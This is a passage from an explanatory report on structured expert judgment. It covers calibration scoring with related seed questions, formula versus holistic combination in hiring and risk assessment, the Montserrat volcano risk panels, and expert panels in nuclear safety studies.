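The calibration score treats every seed question as a separate piece of evidence. But in a study of political violence, eight of the 21 seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in different regions. An unexpected global rise in terrorism would have pushed the true answers towards the top of everyone's ranges. An expert who failed to foresee that rise could then miss on several questions for the same reason and look very overconfident.

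Calleo estimated that the 21 questions on political violence carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. For two other studies, Calleo's estimates were about 13 for 18 questions on terrorism and conflict, and about 11 for 20 questions on oil and economic growth. These estimates depend on how one measures the similarity between questions. Under other reasonable assumptions, the figure for the 21 questions could be anywhere from 8 to 15.

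When seed questions are related, even well-calibrated experts can get low calibration scores. In Calleo's simulations with 20 strongly related seed questions, about a quarter of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, though the test is supposed to give only 5 percent of them scores that low. In 45 published studies, 75 percent of the experts scored below 0.05. If every two seed questions were counted as one independent question, the share would be about 53 percent. Some of the experts who failed the test may therefore have been better calibrated than their scores suggest.

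The weights change less than the scores, because related questions lower everyone's score and often leave the best expert in first place. Under the same assumption, the expert with the most weight would have changed in only 9 percent of the studies. Adjusting the scores did not improve the combined forecasts in the simulations.

Related questions also weaken the evidence from cross-validation. If some of the regional terrorism questions set the weights and others test them, an expert who happened to foresee the global rise will do well on both, so performance weighting will seem to have favored a generally good forecaster. Calleo recommends keeping related questions on the same side of the split. How much this would reduce the 42 wins in 49 studies depends on how many of those panels had related seed questions. The bias Cooke identified works in the opposite direction, so the published advantage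 could be too large or too small.

The simulations also give a reason not to concentrate the weights too much. Weights without an optimised cut-off reduced errors on new questions by 16 to 19 percent compared with equal weights. With the optimised cut-off, which usually left only one or two experts with much weight, errors ranged from 6 percent lower to 1 percent higher than with equal weights. Calleo used invented experts and a different measure of error, so this doesn't overturn the results from real panels, where optimised weights usually did better. But an undecided organiser can reasonably calculate both versions and prefer the one that spreads weight across more of the panel.

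### When to pay for weights

An organiser with a small budget should start by asking experts for ranges and averaging their distributions with equal weights. This achieves most of the improvement in single estimates, and the resulting ranges are usually well calibrated.

Performance weights are worth considering when a narrower range could change the decision. Suppose the equally weighted range for the reach of an avalanche is 2 to 6 kilometres. Narrowing it to 3 to 5 makes no difference to a village 9 kilometres away, but it could decide whether to evacuate one at 5.5 kilometres. The stakes must also justify the extra work. Hemming and colleagues cite the studies of invasive species in the Great Lakes, where the fisheries were extremely valuable and bad management could have ended in court. A record of how each expert performed is useful in such a dispute even if the organiser uses equal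 weights.

The main difficulty is finding good seed questions. The reef researchers struggled to find questions that monitoring data would answer within three to six months, even though the Great Barrier Reef is closely monitored. Cooke and colleagues add that the analyst must understand the statistics and explain them well enough that officials can explain them to their superiors. If the only available seed questions are far from the subject, or are all versions of one question, the money would be better spent on recruiting experts with different knowledge.

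An organiser who does use seed questions should decide beforehand how to choose between performance weights and equal weights. A sensible rule is to use performance weights only if they outperform equal weights in cross-validation that keeps related questions together, and to report the equally weighted answer as well. The organiser should also decide what to do if no expert is calibrated well enough. In the political violence study, all 15 experts who had answered every seed question had calibration scores below 0.001, yet the optimised weights gave one of them 98 percent of the weight. Such a panel needs better experts, which no choice of weights can provide, or much wider ranges.

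## Making the final call: formula or judgment

Once a panel has scored every dimension, someone has to turn the scores into a verdict. Mechanical combination uses a fixed formula, while in holistic combination a person or group weighs the scores. Most of the evidence on which works better comes from hiring and from predictions of violence, because researchers in those fields can check judgments against what people later did.

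### Four ways to finish

Suppose the board in the earlier acquisition example can buy only one of three companies. Company A is the one it has already scored, and the scores for B and C, like A's, are invented.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden liabilities | 55 | 60 | 40 |
| Extra revenue | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| Cost savings | 70 | 55 | 60 |
| Management | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Cultural fit | 25 | 60 | 45 |
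| Unweighted sum, divided by five | 54 | 57 | 55 |
| Weighted formula | 57.1 | 55.7 | 59.3 |
| Directors' verdict | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Average of formula and verdict | 63.6 | 52.9 | 59.6 |

B, which has no serious weakness, has the highest unweighted sum. C scores highest under the weighted formula, which counts extra revenue and cost savings twice because the board decided beforehand that they matter most. For the holistic verdict, the directors look at all the scores and then rate each company as a whole. They prefer A because its cost savings impress them and they think they can handle the clash of cultures.

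The average of the formula's result and the verdict also favours A, but only because the verdicts span 20 points and the formula's results span less than 4, so the verdicts count for much more. If the board first rescales both so that the lowest company gets 0 and the highest gets 100, C averages 75 and A averages 70.

The weights matter here because the companies' scores are so close. Over many cases they usually matter much less. If the five scores vary equally and each pair has a correlation of 0.3, the weighted formula correlates at 0.98 with the unweighted sum. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with five job candidates. Doubling the weight of the ability test and the interview makes two candidates swap places, but the same candidate still comes first.

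The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, is an unweighted sum of ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour. Unweighted sums work when all the scores are on the same scale and a higher score is always a good sign. According to Meijer and colleagues, they often predict almost as well as sums with weights estimated from data, especially when the data cover fewer than about 200 people.

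An unweighted sum can predict poorly when one score is much more informative than the others. Suppose a test correlates .5 with later performance, an interview correlates only .1 with it, and the two correlate .5 with each other. Their sum correlates .35 with performance, so an employer would do better to use the test alone.

### Evidence from hiring

In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled 25 samples from 17 studies comparing formulas with human judgment. The judges almost always had all the information the formulas used, and in many cases they had more. They also knew the jobs and organisations in question. The table shows the correlation between each kind of prediction and later outcomes.

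| Outcome | Samples | Holistic | Formula | Formula, strictest correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job performance | 9 | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| Academic grades | 6 | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic results | 3 | .46 | .47 | .46 |

The formula's validity for predicting job performance is .44, more than 50 percent higher than the .28 for holistic judgment. If an employer picks the higher-scoring of two random applicants, that applicant will be the better performer about 65 percent of the time with the formula and about 59 percent of the time with holistic judgment.

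The corrections are necessary because weights estimated from one group of people partly reflect chance, so they predict less well for the next group. The strictest correction estimates how well the same weights would predict for new applicants. It reduces the formula's advantage for job performance to 43 percent and eliminates it for advancement.

Estimated weights can't explain the whole advantage, however. In five of the nine job performance samples, the formula was a plain sum or average, and it predicted performance better than the judges did in all five. Its average validity, weighted by sample size, was about .32, compared with .22 for the judges. Four of these five samples are unpublished, which makes them hard to check.

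The advantage of formulas over judgment is less clear in other fields. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, but they did substantially better in only 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

A review of 41 medical studies, *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination compared to prognostic clinical prediction models*, found that doctors often did as well as the formulas. This may be because a doctor at the bedside notices things the formula leaves out. But 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias, so they are weak evidence that doctors can match a good formula.

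### Why people do worse with the same information

Kuncel and colleagues explain their results with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. If a judge has no useful insight beyond a weighted sum of the scores, the model gives the judge's accuracy as

*R*ₑ × *G* × *R*ₛ

*R*ₑ is the accuracy of the best weighted sum. *G* measures how closely the judge's usual weights match the best ones, and *R*ₛ measures how consistently the judge applies those usual weights. Both are correlations, so they can't exceed 1.

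Suppose that *R*ₑ is .44, *G* is .85 and *R*ₛ is .75. The judge's accuracy is then .28, the same as for job performance in the table. A formula that applied the judge's usual weights every time would have an accuracy of .37, so inconsistency accounts for over half of the drop from .44 to .28. In real studies too, a formula built from an expert's past judgments usually predicts better than the expert.

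Judges can easily miss their own inconsistency. A director may say that cultural fit matters less for company A because its managers are so capable, and more for company C because the two head offices are far apart. Each reason sounds sensible, but the director is using a different formula for each company. Such adjustments would improve accuracy if they reflected real insight, but a review by Karelaia and Hogarth, cited by Kuncel and colleagues, found that judges typically add little or nothing to what a weighted sum can predict.

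People also give weight to things that don't matter. *In hiring, algorithms beat instinct* (Kuncel, Klieger and Ones, 2014) mentions applicants' remarks as one distraction. A remark can't affect a formula's result unless someone has scored it.

Holistic verdicts still have value. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) covered 39 studies in which assessors combined several kinds of information into an overall recommendation. The recommendations predicted performance, and did so better when the same assessor saw every candidate. That fits the lens model, since different assessors are likely to weight the information differently. However, the review found considerable evidence of publication bias, so the true validity may be lower.

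### Final ratings in violence-risk assessment

The closest field test of giving a verdict after separate scores comes from psychiatric hospitals and the criminal justice system. In structured professional judgment, a method for individual clinicians rather than panels, a clinician rates someone on a list of risk factors and then gives a final rating of low, moderate or high risk. The HCR-20, for example, has 20 factors whose scores add up to between 0 and 40, but clinicians are free to depart from the sum. The developers want them to "tell a story about an individual" that explains the person's violence. Psychologists who distrust overall impressions would expect this step to do harm, because a coherent story can be wrong.

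The dissertation *The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk Ratings* (Chevalier, 2017) compared the final ratings with the summed scores in 69 samples totalling 10,871 people. It measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of .5 is no better than chance. The average was .701 for the final rating and .698 for the sum. The two differed significantly in only eight samples, five of which favoured the final rating.

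The final rating did well for a measure with only three levels, which can't distinguish among the many people given the same rating. It also contained information that the sum lacked. Chevalier could test both predictors together in 23 samples. Among people with the same summed score, those rated one level higher had about twice the odds of reoffending (an odds ratio of 1.96). Each extra point on the sum multiplied the odds by 1.09, so one rating level was equivalent to roughly eight points.

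*Performance Indicators of the Structured Professional Judgment Approach for Assessing Risk for Violence to Others*, an earlier dissertation (Guy, 2008), also found in favour of final ratings. It drew on 113 reports. In the 44 samples that allowed a direct comparison, neither structured professional judgment nor statistical formulas were clearly better. Two of the HCR-20's developers supervised the work, which is a reason for caution, although Chevalier found no sign that researchers' allegiances affected the results.

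Sexual offending may be an exception. Chevalier cites a 2009 meta-analysis by Hanson and Morton-Bourgon in which the summed score of one structured tool separated reoffenders from others by 0.66 standard deviations, while the final rating separated them by 0.46.

Whether either method beats unstructured judgment was less certain than many psychologists believed. In *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?* (2021), Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined nine earlier reviews that had all favoured structured methods. None had compared risk assessment tools directly with unstructured judgment. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89 percent had a high risk of bias. Many of the studies had treated decisions, such as whether to release someone, as predictions instead of measuring clinicians'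 actual predictions.

In 2025 Viljoen and Goossens made the missing comparison, using 31 studies that had tested tools and unstructured judgment side by side, with 45,673 risk judgments in total. The tools' summed scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did, and the result held after the researchers allowed for the risk of bias. They did not test final ratings, so the case for final ratings over unstructured judgment rests partly on Chevalier's finding that final ratings are about as accurate as summed scores.

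Letting clinicians overrule a formula has made predictions less accurate. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use in structured risk assessments* (2025) examined tools that set a risk level by formula but let the assessor change it. Among offenders whose level an assessor changed, predictive accuracy (AUC) fell from .674 before the change to .593 after it.

This result is compatible with Chevalier's if clinicians are good at rating risk in general but bad at recognising when a formula is wrong about a particular person. It is also a reason to average the assessor's verdict with the formula's rather than let the assessor override the formula. An average gives the assessor's verdict the same limited weight in every case, while an override gives it full weight in whichever cases the assessor chooses.

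### Should a board fix its weights?

Lovallo and co-authors advise boards not to assign explicit weights to their scores. They write that executives reject explicit weights because weighting makes decisions mechanical and leaves no room for intuition, including intuition about how the criteria interact. Their argument is partly practical, about what executives will accept, and partly about accuracy, since it implies that weights can miss those interactions.

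A formula can account for interactions between criteria if the board has foreseen them. For example, a poor cultural fit may be harmless if the two companies will operate separately but disastrous if they will share an office, so the formula could count cultural fit double if the workforces will merge. A formula can also include a veto. If the board had decided beforehand to reject any company that scored below 30 for cultural fit, company A would be rejected whatever the other weights were. The make-or-break dimensions that Lovallo and co-authors recommend are close to this kind of veto.

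A better argument for judgment is that factors may interact in ways nobody has foreseen. The research on hiring suggests that people rarely spot useful interactions, but employers score similar candidates for similar jobs many times. A large acquisition is more likely to involve a combination of facts that no one on the board has seen before.

A more accurate formula is no use if the directors ignore it, and the concern that they might is well founded. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 1987 survey in which only 2 percent of people who assessed individual job candidates used purely mechanical methods, while close to half combined statistical and holistic ones. Meijer and colleagues suggest that people dislike formulas partly because they lose their sense of autonomy.

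One compromise is to add the directors' verdict to the formula as another score. Its effect on accuracy depends on how good the verdict is. If the formula has validity *v*₁, the verdict has validity *v*₂, and the correlation between them is *ρ*, their average on a common scale has validity

(*v*₁ + *v*₂)/√(2(1 + *ρ*))

With the hiring figures of .40 and .28 and a *ρ* of .6, this is .38, slightly worse than the formula alone. The average would beat the formula only if *ρ* were below about .45. In Chevalier's samples, as in the army interview, the formula and the verdict were about equally accurate, so the verdict was worth including.

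*Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (2025) found that scoring tools generally predicted complications and deaths after surgery better than surgeons did, but that tools combining a score with the surgeon's judgment did best.

### When there is only one decision

Kuncel and colleagues argue that an organisation can use a formula without local outcome data, which boards often lack. It can take the weights from published research, average the weights that several experts suggest, or use an unweighted sum, which requires no estimates. They add that if circumstances change, experts can change the weights and still use the formula to combine the scores.

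Lack of data is a problem for intuition too, because directors have had little chance to discover that the weights they give to different factors are wrong. Kahneman made the same argument about chief executives.

Still, the evidence for formulas applies less directly to a single yes-or-no decision. Correlations and AUCs measure how well a method ranks cases, and a board considering one company has nothing to rank. Company A's unweighted average is 54, but someone has to decide whether 54 is good enough, and a method that ranks well won't necessarily give a sensible answer. The surgeons in the 2025 review, for instance, were good at telling which patients were more likely to die, but consistently overestimated the risk.

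A board can roughly check the cut-off by scoring its past acquisitions with the same formula, using only the documents available at the time. If the deals it now regrets mostly scored below 60, a score of 54 is a warning. With only three or four past deals, this can show little more than whether the cut-off is absurd.

### Which ending suits which decision

A formula with estimated weights is best when an organisation makes the same kind of decision hundreds of times and learns the results. If people must make the final choice, the organisation can use the formula to draw up a shortlist and let them choose from it. Meijer and colleagues expect this to reduce accuracy only slightly, because most of the shortlisted candidates will be good.

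An unweighted sum is a sensible default when there are several useful scores but too few past results to estimate weights. It requires the organisation to be confident that a higher score on each dimension is better, and that no single dimension is much more important than the rest. If one dimension is much more important, giving it a rough double weight or a veto is better than weighting all the scores equally.

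Averaging the formula's result with the judges' verdicts makes sense when the judges know relevant things that the scores leave out, and when there is some reason to think their verdicts are about as accurate as the formula. The judges should see the individual scores but record their verdicts before they see the formula's result. Otherwise they may move towards it, and their verdicts will add little information to the average.

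A holistic verdict is most defensible when the decision is rare and the facts are unusual, especially if nobody can say in advance what cut-off would be right. The board can still reduce noise by having each director write down a verdict privately and averaging the answers, which Kuncel and colleagues consider the most promising way to improve expert judgment. They also suggest that people record their reasons whenever they depart from the formula. For company A, the directors would have to write down why a cultural fit score of 25 did not worry them, and in a few years someone could check whether they were right.

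## Volcano crises: panels that advise again and again

On Montserrat, scientists answered similar questions about the same volcano for years, so they could compare many of their answers with what it did.

The eruption began with steam explosions in July 1995. From that November, thick lava piled up in the crater and formed a steep, unstable dome. Whenever part of the dome collapsed, avalanches of hot rock, gas and ash ran down the valleys. By the end of 1997, about 90 percent of Montserrat's roughly 10,000 residents had had to move at least once, and over two thirds had left the island, according to *An Evaluation of HMG's Response to the Montserrat Volcanic Emergency* (Clay, Barrow and colleagues, 1999). The dome grew in several episodes, the last ending in February 2010.

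### The first elicitations

Willy Aspinall introduced Cooke's method in the first weeks of the crisis. The organisers polled nearly everyone at the new Montserrat Volcano Observatory, including local technicians whose views Aspinall thought a traditional hierarchy would have ignored. Over the next decade more than 70 people worked there, and almost all of them took the same hastily written test. With the standard scoring, the best scorer would have had 48,000 times the weight of the worst. Aspinall showed that a less demanding version of the test reduced this ratio to 27, which stakeholders might find easier to accept, but it also widened the panel's combined ranges.

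In March 1997, ten observatory staff and five scientists in Britain took part in an elicitation. Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997) describes the method as experimental and the results as only part of the information the chief scientist used to advise the authorities. The participants thought the most likely activity over the next few months was further avalanches down the Tar River valley, to the east. On average they expected the eruption to last another 2.4 years, although their range extended to about 50 years. The observatory warned readers not to take the average literally, and lava was still emerging on and off almost 13 years later.

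### The deaths of 25 June 1997

By late May the dome had filled the crater, and rock was falling down the northern slopes for the first time. The observatory issued warnings throughout June and updated its risk map on the 6th and 24th. At 12.55 on 25 June, 4 to 5 million cubic metres of the dome began to collapse. Within 25 minutes, avalanches had swept down the northern side of the volcano and killed at least 19 people.

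Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Pyroclastic Flow Activity on 25 June 1997* (1997) names eight badly damaged villages. All eight were in the three most dangerous of the seven zones on the 6 June map, as listed in Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Definition Of Boundary Limits and Volcanic Risk Map for Soufriere Hills Volcano* (1997). So the scientists had correctly identified the dangerous areas by June, although in March they had expected the avalanches to go east. Aspinall and Wadge write that a risk assessment is valid only until the next significant event, and the March assessment was out of date by the end of May.

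Better probabilities might not have kept the victims out of the exclusion zone. ZJB Radio's *Premier Donaldson Romeo Releases 2005 Letter to Former UK Prime Minister* (2018) quotes the inquest jury's comment on the "persistently deplorable conditions" in the public shelters for evacuees. Discover Montserrat's *Premier Meade Summarises Key Lessons Montserrat Learned from Lives Lost* (2025) reports that the inquest also found that keeping the airport open had contributed to the deaths.

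The scientists had warned about the airport, where people would have had only 90 seconds to escape in the worst case. When the authorities kept it open anyway, the scientists felt bound to help and stationed observers there. On 25 June everyone got out in less than five minutes, and the avalanche stopped about 100 metres away. Clay and colleagues suggest that luck played a part, because a small late change at the summit had sent the avalanche along a longer route.

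The observatory also had to advise the police hour by hour. Early that morning it told them not to open the checkpoint to Plymouth, the evacuated capital. At 8.20 it advised that essential workers could enter, and at about 12.30 the checkpoint closed again. A panel that forecasts six months ahead can't help with decisions like these, so an island in this position needs an observatory as well.

### From warnings to a table of risks

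After the deaths, officials replaced the seven zones, which had been hard to explain and enforce, with three: an exclusion zone, a buffer zone and a safe zone. When the scientists recommended evacuating Salem that September, officials could not tell from the scientists' figures whether the north was safe. On 12 November a British minister told Parliament that the latest advice raised further concerns about the north (Hansard (1997)). Three weeks later the scientists met in Antigua to supply the probabilities for a full risk assessment.

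Baxter and colleagues turned the scientists' ranges into estimates of deaths by simulation. A computer ran through the next six months 10,000 times. Each time, it drew random values from the ranges for how likely each kind of eruption was, where it would strike and what share of the people there it would kill. The researchers repeated this for different distributions of the population:

| Where people live | Chance of at least one death | Chance of ten or more deaths |
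| --- | --- | --- |
| As in November 1997 | 9–13% | 1.0–1.5% |
| Nobody in the exclusion zone | 0.35–0.5% | 0.26–0.35% |
| Everyone in the north | 0.18–0.22% | 0.10% |

Officials could see from these figures that enforcing the existing boundary would cut the chance of any deaths from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 200 or less. Moving everyone north would roughly halve the remaining risk but uproot many more people.

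### A standing panel

The Antigua meeting began a regular series. A Risk Assessment Panel of observatory scientists and outside experts met about every six months, and sooner if the volcano's behaviour changed significantly. In 2003 a Scientific Advisory Committee appointed by the British government took over. At a typical meeting, members reviewed the observatory's data, computer models and the history of similar volcanoes. They then gave probabilities for 10 to 30 scenarios, such as a large dome collapse or a sideways blast, usually for the coming year. Aspinall and Wadge report that the committee kept the same method for calculating risk so that officials could compare one assessment with the next.

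In 2002 the panel had to assess the danger to homes in the lower Belham Valley, north-west of the volcano. Sparks, who chaired the panel, and Aspinall describe in *Volcanic Activity* how members estimated the chance that an avalanche would reach the area within six months. Members concluded that a collapse of 3 million cubic metres would probably reach the lower valley and that one of 10 million would cover most of it. They then considered how often such collapses happened and which way the dome was growing. They also allowed for collapses triggered by heavy rain, and for the chance that the eruption would stop or the dome would collapse in another direction first.

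The panel estimated that evacuating the area would reduce the risk of mass casualties about tenfold. The governor ordered people out that October, as Science (2003) reported. On 12 July 2003 a huge collapse to the east removed the threat, and residents returned in August.

The panel had allowed for a collapse in another direction, and its probabilities can be judged only over a long run of forecasts. Some residents may have concluded, though, that they had spent ten months away from home for nothing.

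### How good were the forecasts?

Aspinall (2013), in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, compared 110 of the panel's forecasts with what happened. Of these, 84 did better than an uninformed baseline, including 61 of the 75 about life-critical events (81 percent, though Aspinall and Wadge give 83 percent).

The comparison uses the Brier score, the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The baseline is a forecaster who always gives the event's overall frequency, *q*, as the probability, and so scores *q*(1 − *q*) on average.

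This is encouraging, but counting wins can be misleading. Suppose the events happen one time in five. A forecaster who knows nothing else about the volcano and always says 20 percent scores 0.04 when nothing happens and 0.64 when something does, an average of 0.16. If we compare each score with that average, the forecaster "wins" four times out of five. If Aspinall compared each forecast this way, a success rate of 81 percent may not show much skill. The panel's average score would be better evidence.

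Aspinall notes that some of the 14 life-critical forecasts that failed to beat the baseline were about important life-threatening events, and interprets this as caution. Erring this way may be reasonable for a safety panel, but it harms people who lose access to their homes.

The published counts compare the panel with a baseline but not with its individual members, so they don't show whether combining the scientists' answers or using Cooke's weights helped. In *Metrics for expert judgement in volcanic hazard assessment*, Flandoli, Giorgi and colleagues (2009) compared those weights with their own new method. Aspinall, who worked on the comparison, recommends Cooke's weights for estimating uncertainty and the newer method for single best estimates.

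Aspinall and Wadge, who both served on the committee, add that no event had surprised the scientists or been larger than those in their scenarios. They report that the volcano killed nobody between June 1997 and 2014, although several avalanches could easily have killed people if officials had not restricted access. The panel shares the credit for this with the observatory and the officials.

### What made the forecasts checkable

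The panel could check its forecasts because it asked similar questions at each meeting, mostly about the next six or twelve months, and because a dome collapse is hard to miss. Officials also couldn't influence the volcano, so even after they evacuated the Belham Valley, the scientists could score their forecasts of a collapse, though not their forecasts of deaths.

The wording of a forecast also affects how easily it can be scored. In November 2022 the committee did not expect any increase in activity in the coming year, according to Discover Montserrat's *Increased Volcanic Activity Unlikely in the Coming Year, Says Scientific Advisory Committee* (2022). In December 2023 it reported an increase in "unrest" but still considered explosions and avalanches unlikely (COMET's *Montserrat Volcano Observatory*). Whether the 2022 forecast was right depends on whether unrest counts as activity. One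 of the panel's earlier questions was easier to score. The panel gave a 34 percent probability, with a range from 6 to 66, that the next significant development within a year would be the return of flowing lava.

The committee now meets once a year. At its thirtieth meeting, in November 2025, it found that activity was still low, according to Discover Montserrat's *Preliminary Statement on the Soufrière Hills Volcano from SAC 30* (2025). Between meetings, scientists can use a Bayesian network, a model that updates a probability as new observations arrive. In Aspinall's example for Montserrat, the chance that the eruption would restart started at 23 percent. It rose to 42 percent if instruments detected swelling deep underground and high gas output, and to 63 percent if they also detected low-frequency earthquakes.

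### Planning for Naples without an eruption

Vesuvius last erupted in 1944, so experts on it have had no comparable chance to check their forecasts. Neri, Aspinall and colleagues (2008) used expert elicitation, along with data on past eruptions, to build an event tree, a branching diagram of what could happen with a probability on each branch. Their tree runs from the start of an eruption to its effects on people and buildings.

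Experts also estimated the chance that a fairly large eruption would send hot avalanches into each of five sectors around the volcano. Their middle estimates were above 90 percent for four sectors and 45 percent for the fifth, where the range was 10 to 84 percent. An evacuation planner can act on the first four estimates, but the fifth mostly reflects the experts' uncertainty.

It is also uncertain where the next eruption will start. Tadini, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2017) put the chance that it will be outside the present crater but still within the caldera (the large volcanic basin) at more than 50 percent. A single eruption would provide little evidence for or against that figure, so the best available test of the experts is how well they answer seed questions.

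At Campi Flegrei, a restless caldera west of Naples, experts have used elicitation to prepare for a crisis. During a quiet period they agreed which measurements would count as abnormal and how much weight each should have. A computer model applies these rules to new monitoring data and estimates the chance of an eruption. Other scientists could examine the rules before anyone needed them, and the experts did not have to invent them during an emergency. As activity has increased in recent years, the experts have held new sessions to revise the thresholds, with more data but also under more of the pressure that starting early was meant to avoid.

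Panels can also prepare by rehearsing. Tadini, Harris and colleagues ran a rehearsal for Piton de la Fournaise, a volcano on the island of La Réunion (*Structured elicitation of expert judgement in real-time eruption scenarios*, 2022). The questions included how likely an eruption was within a set time and how soon lava would reach a critical place. The researchers recommended including well-prepared elicitations in evacuation plans. Organisers can use a rehearsal to find confusing questions before a real crisis, but it can't show whether the answers are accurate.

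### Keeping the estimate apart from the decision

On Montserrat the committee estimated the risks, the observatory recommended changes to the hazard level, and the authorities decided where people could go. Aspinall and Wadge could trace few, if any, of the authorities' decisions to specific advice from the committee, although most were consistent with it. The authorities had no formal way of telling the committee why they moved a boundary, so its members could not easily learn which estimates had influenced decisions. Officials can explain their decisions to scientists and still make those decisions themselves.

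The division of roles was less clear in 1997. According to Clay and colleagues, the early risk maps involved trade-offs between danger and short-term economic benefits. A resident could not tell from such a map whether a village was left open because the scientists considered it fairly safe or because closing it would have cost too much. When the scientists then called Salem "unsafe", they were also judging how much risk its residents should accept. Donovan and Oppenheimer (2015) point out that calling land safe or unsafe can have wide consequences, particularly on small islands, where land and identity may be closely linked.

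Scientists may also soften their estimates if they expect to be blamed for an unpopular decision. Aspinall argues that a formal elicitation partly protects them, because they answer semi-confidentially and officials receive the group's combined view. They can then say what they believe about life-and-death questions more easily than they could in front of politicians and journalists.

Officials have to consider things that volcanologists can't assess. In 1997 Britain's chief scientific adviser and England's chief medical officer strongly urged everyone to leave the central zone because of the ash. The authorities instead told residents about the risks and let them choose. Clay and colleagues link this decision to slow homebuilding in the north. The housing shortage may have been a good reason not to force people out, but not to lower the estimate of the danger.

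## Nuclear plants and dams: panels on rare failures

Unlike the scientists on Montserrat, experts on reactor meltdowns and dam failures can seldom check their forecasts, because most will never see the failure they are asked about. Panels in these fields have had to earn trust in other ways.

### The American reactor study

In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published NUREG-1150, a study of the risk of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants. Its analysts estimated how often a reactor core might be damaged, whether the containment building would hold, how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm.

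The analysts could get failure rates for pumps and valves from operating records, but no plant had a record of how much hydrogen a melting core produces or what pressure would burst the containment. They gave 28 such issues to seven panels of 3 to 10 experts, choosing issues that were very uncertain, mattered a great deal to the overall risk, and had no widely accepted data.

The experts came from industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors. They first trained in estimating probabilities and heard presentations of the evidence, which often took several days. They then had one to four months for their own analyses. At a final meeting they explained their methods to one another but did not share their numbers, because the organisers feared that people would conform. Each expert then gave estimates privately to analysts, who averaged the panel's distributions with equal weights.

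A computer drew values from all these distributions many times, much as Baxter and colleagues did for Montserrat. In one of the study's examples, the average estimate for core damage from causes inside the plant was 4.1 in 100,000 per year of operation. Accidents that began with a loss of outside electricity accounted for about two thirds of that figure. A plant owner can learn from this breakdown that backup power deserves attention, even if the total is several times too high or too low.

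Nobody checked how good the experts' ranges were. The experts practised on almanac questions, but the analysts did not use the answers to score them. The NRC acknowledged that the final distributions were subjective because many of the inputs were.

### Scoring the nuclear experts

In 1991 the NRC and the European Commission began a joint study of what happens after radioactive material escapes from a plant. The study used eight joint panels of 6 to 10 experts, who together answered 1,920 questions (Goossens, Harper and colleagues, 2000, *Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis*).

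The organisers asked only about things that someone could in principle measure. Goossens and Cooke's *Expert judgement elicitation on probabilistic accident consequence codes* gives the example of the fraction of airborne iodine that 2 millimetres of rain would remove in an hour. Experts could answer such questions without accepting the models in either commission's computer program, and the analysts then converted the answers into inputs for the programs.

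The width of the ranges depended on the evidence the experts had. Those who estimated radiation doses from material on the ground relied mostly on observations from the Chernobyl accident, and their ranges were fairly narrow. When experts estimated how much settled material would be stirred back into the air, the panel's 95 percent quantile was more than 10,000 times its 5 percent quantile.

The official results used equal weights, mainly to make sure that they included different approaches to modelling. But the organisers also collected answers to seed questions, and Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, published scores for seven groups of experts:

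| Subject | Experts scored | Seed questions | Calibration, equal weights | Calibration, performance weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread through the air | 8 | 23 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Settling in dry weather | 8 | 14 | 0.001 | 0.52 |
| Washout by rain | 7 | 19 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Uptake by animals | 7 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Doses inside the body | 8 | 55 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Early health effects | 9 | 15 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
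| Movement through soil | 4 | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The scores in the last column are too favorable, because the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them. The equal-weights scores don't have this problem, but they are worrying because three of the seven are below 0.05, whereas only four of the other 38 panels in the collection scored 0.05 or less with equal weights. On settling in dry weather, 13 of the 14 true values lay above the combined median, so the experts shared a bias that averaging could not remove. Performance weighting gave all the weight to one expert who had largely avoided that bias.

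Every expert did badly on movement through soil, and so did every way of combining their judgments. Cooke and Goossens re-examined the data, found no satisfactory explanation, and attributed the result to a small panel and bad luck. Luck alone seems unlikely, since a well-calibrated expert would score as low as 0.0001 only about once in 10,000 tries if the questions were independent. A shared misconception or closely related seed questions would explain it better. Without seed questions, the soil estimates would have looked as trustworthy as the others.

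### Earthquakes and the informed community

For earthquakes, American regulators instead relied on two large projects that had used expert panels to estimate how often strong shaking would strike each nuclear plant site east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran one for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, sponsored the other. According to the NRC, the average results of the two projects differed significantly, as did the assessments of individual experts within each. The NRC considered both projects equally valid, so NUREG-1150 gave two sets of earthquake results.

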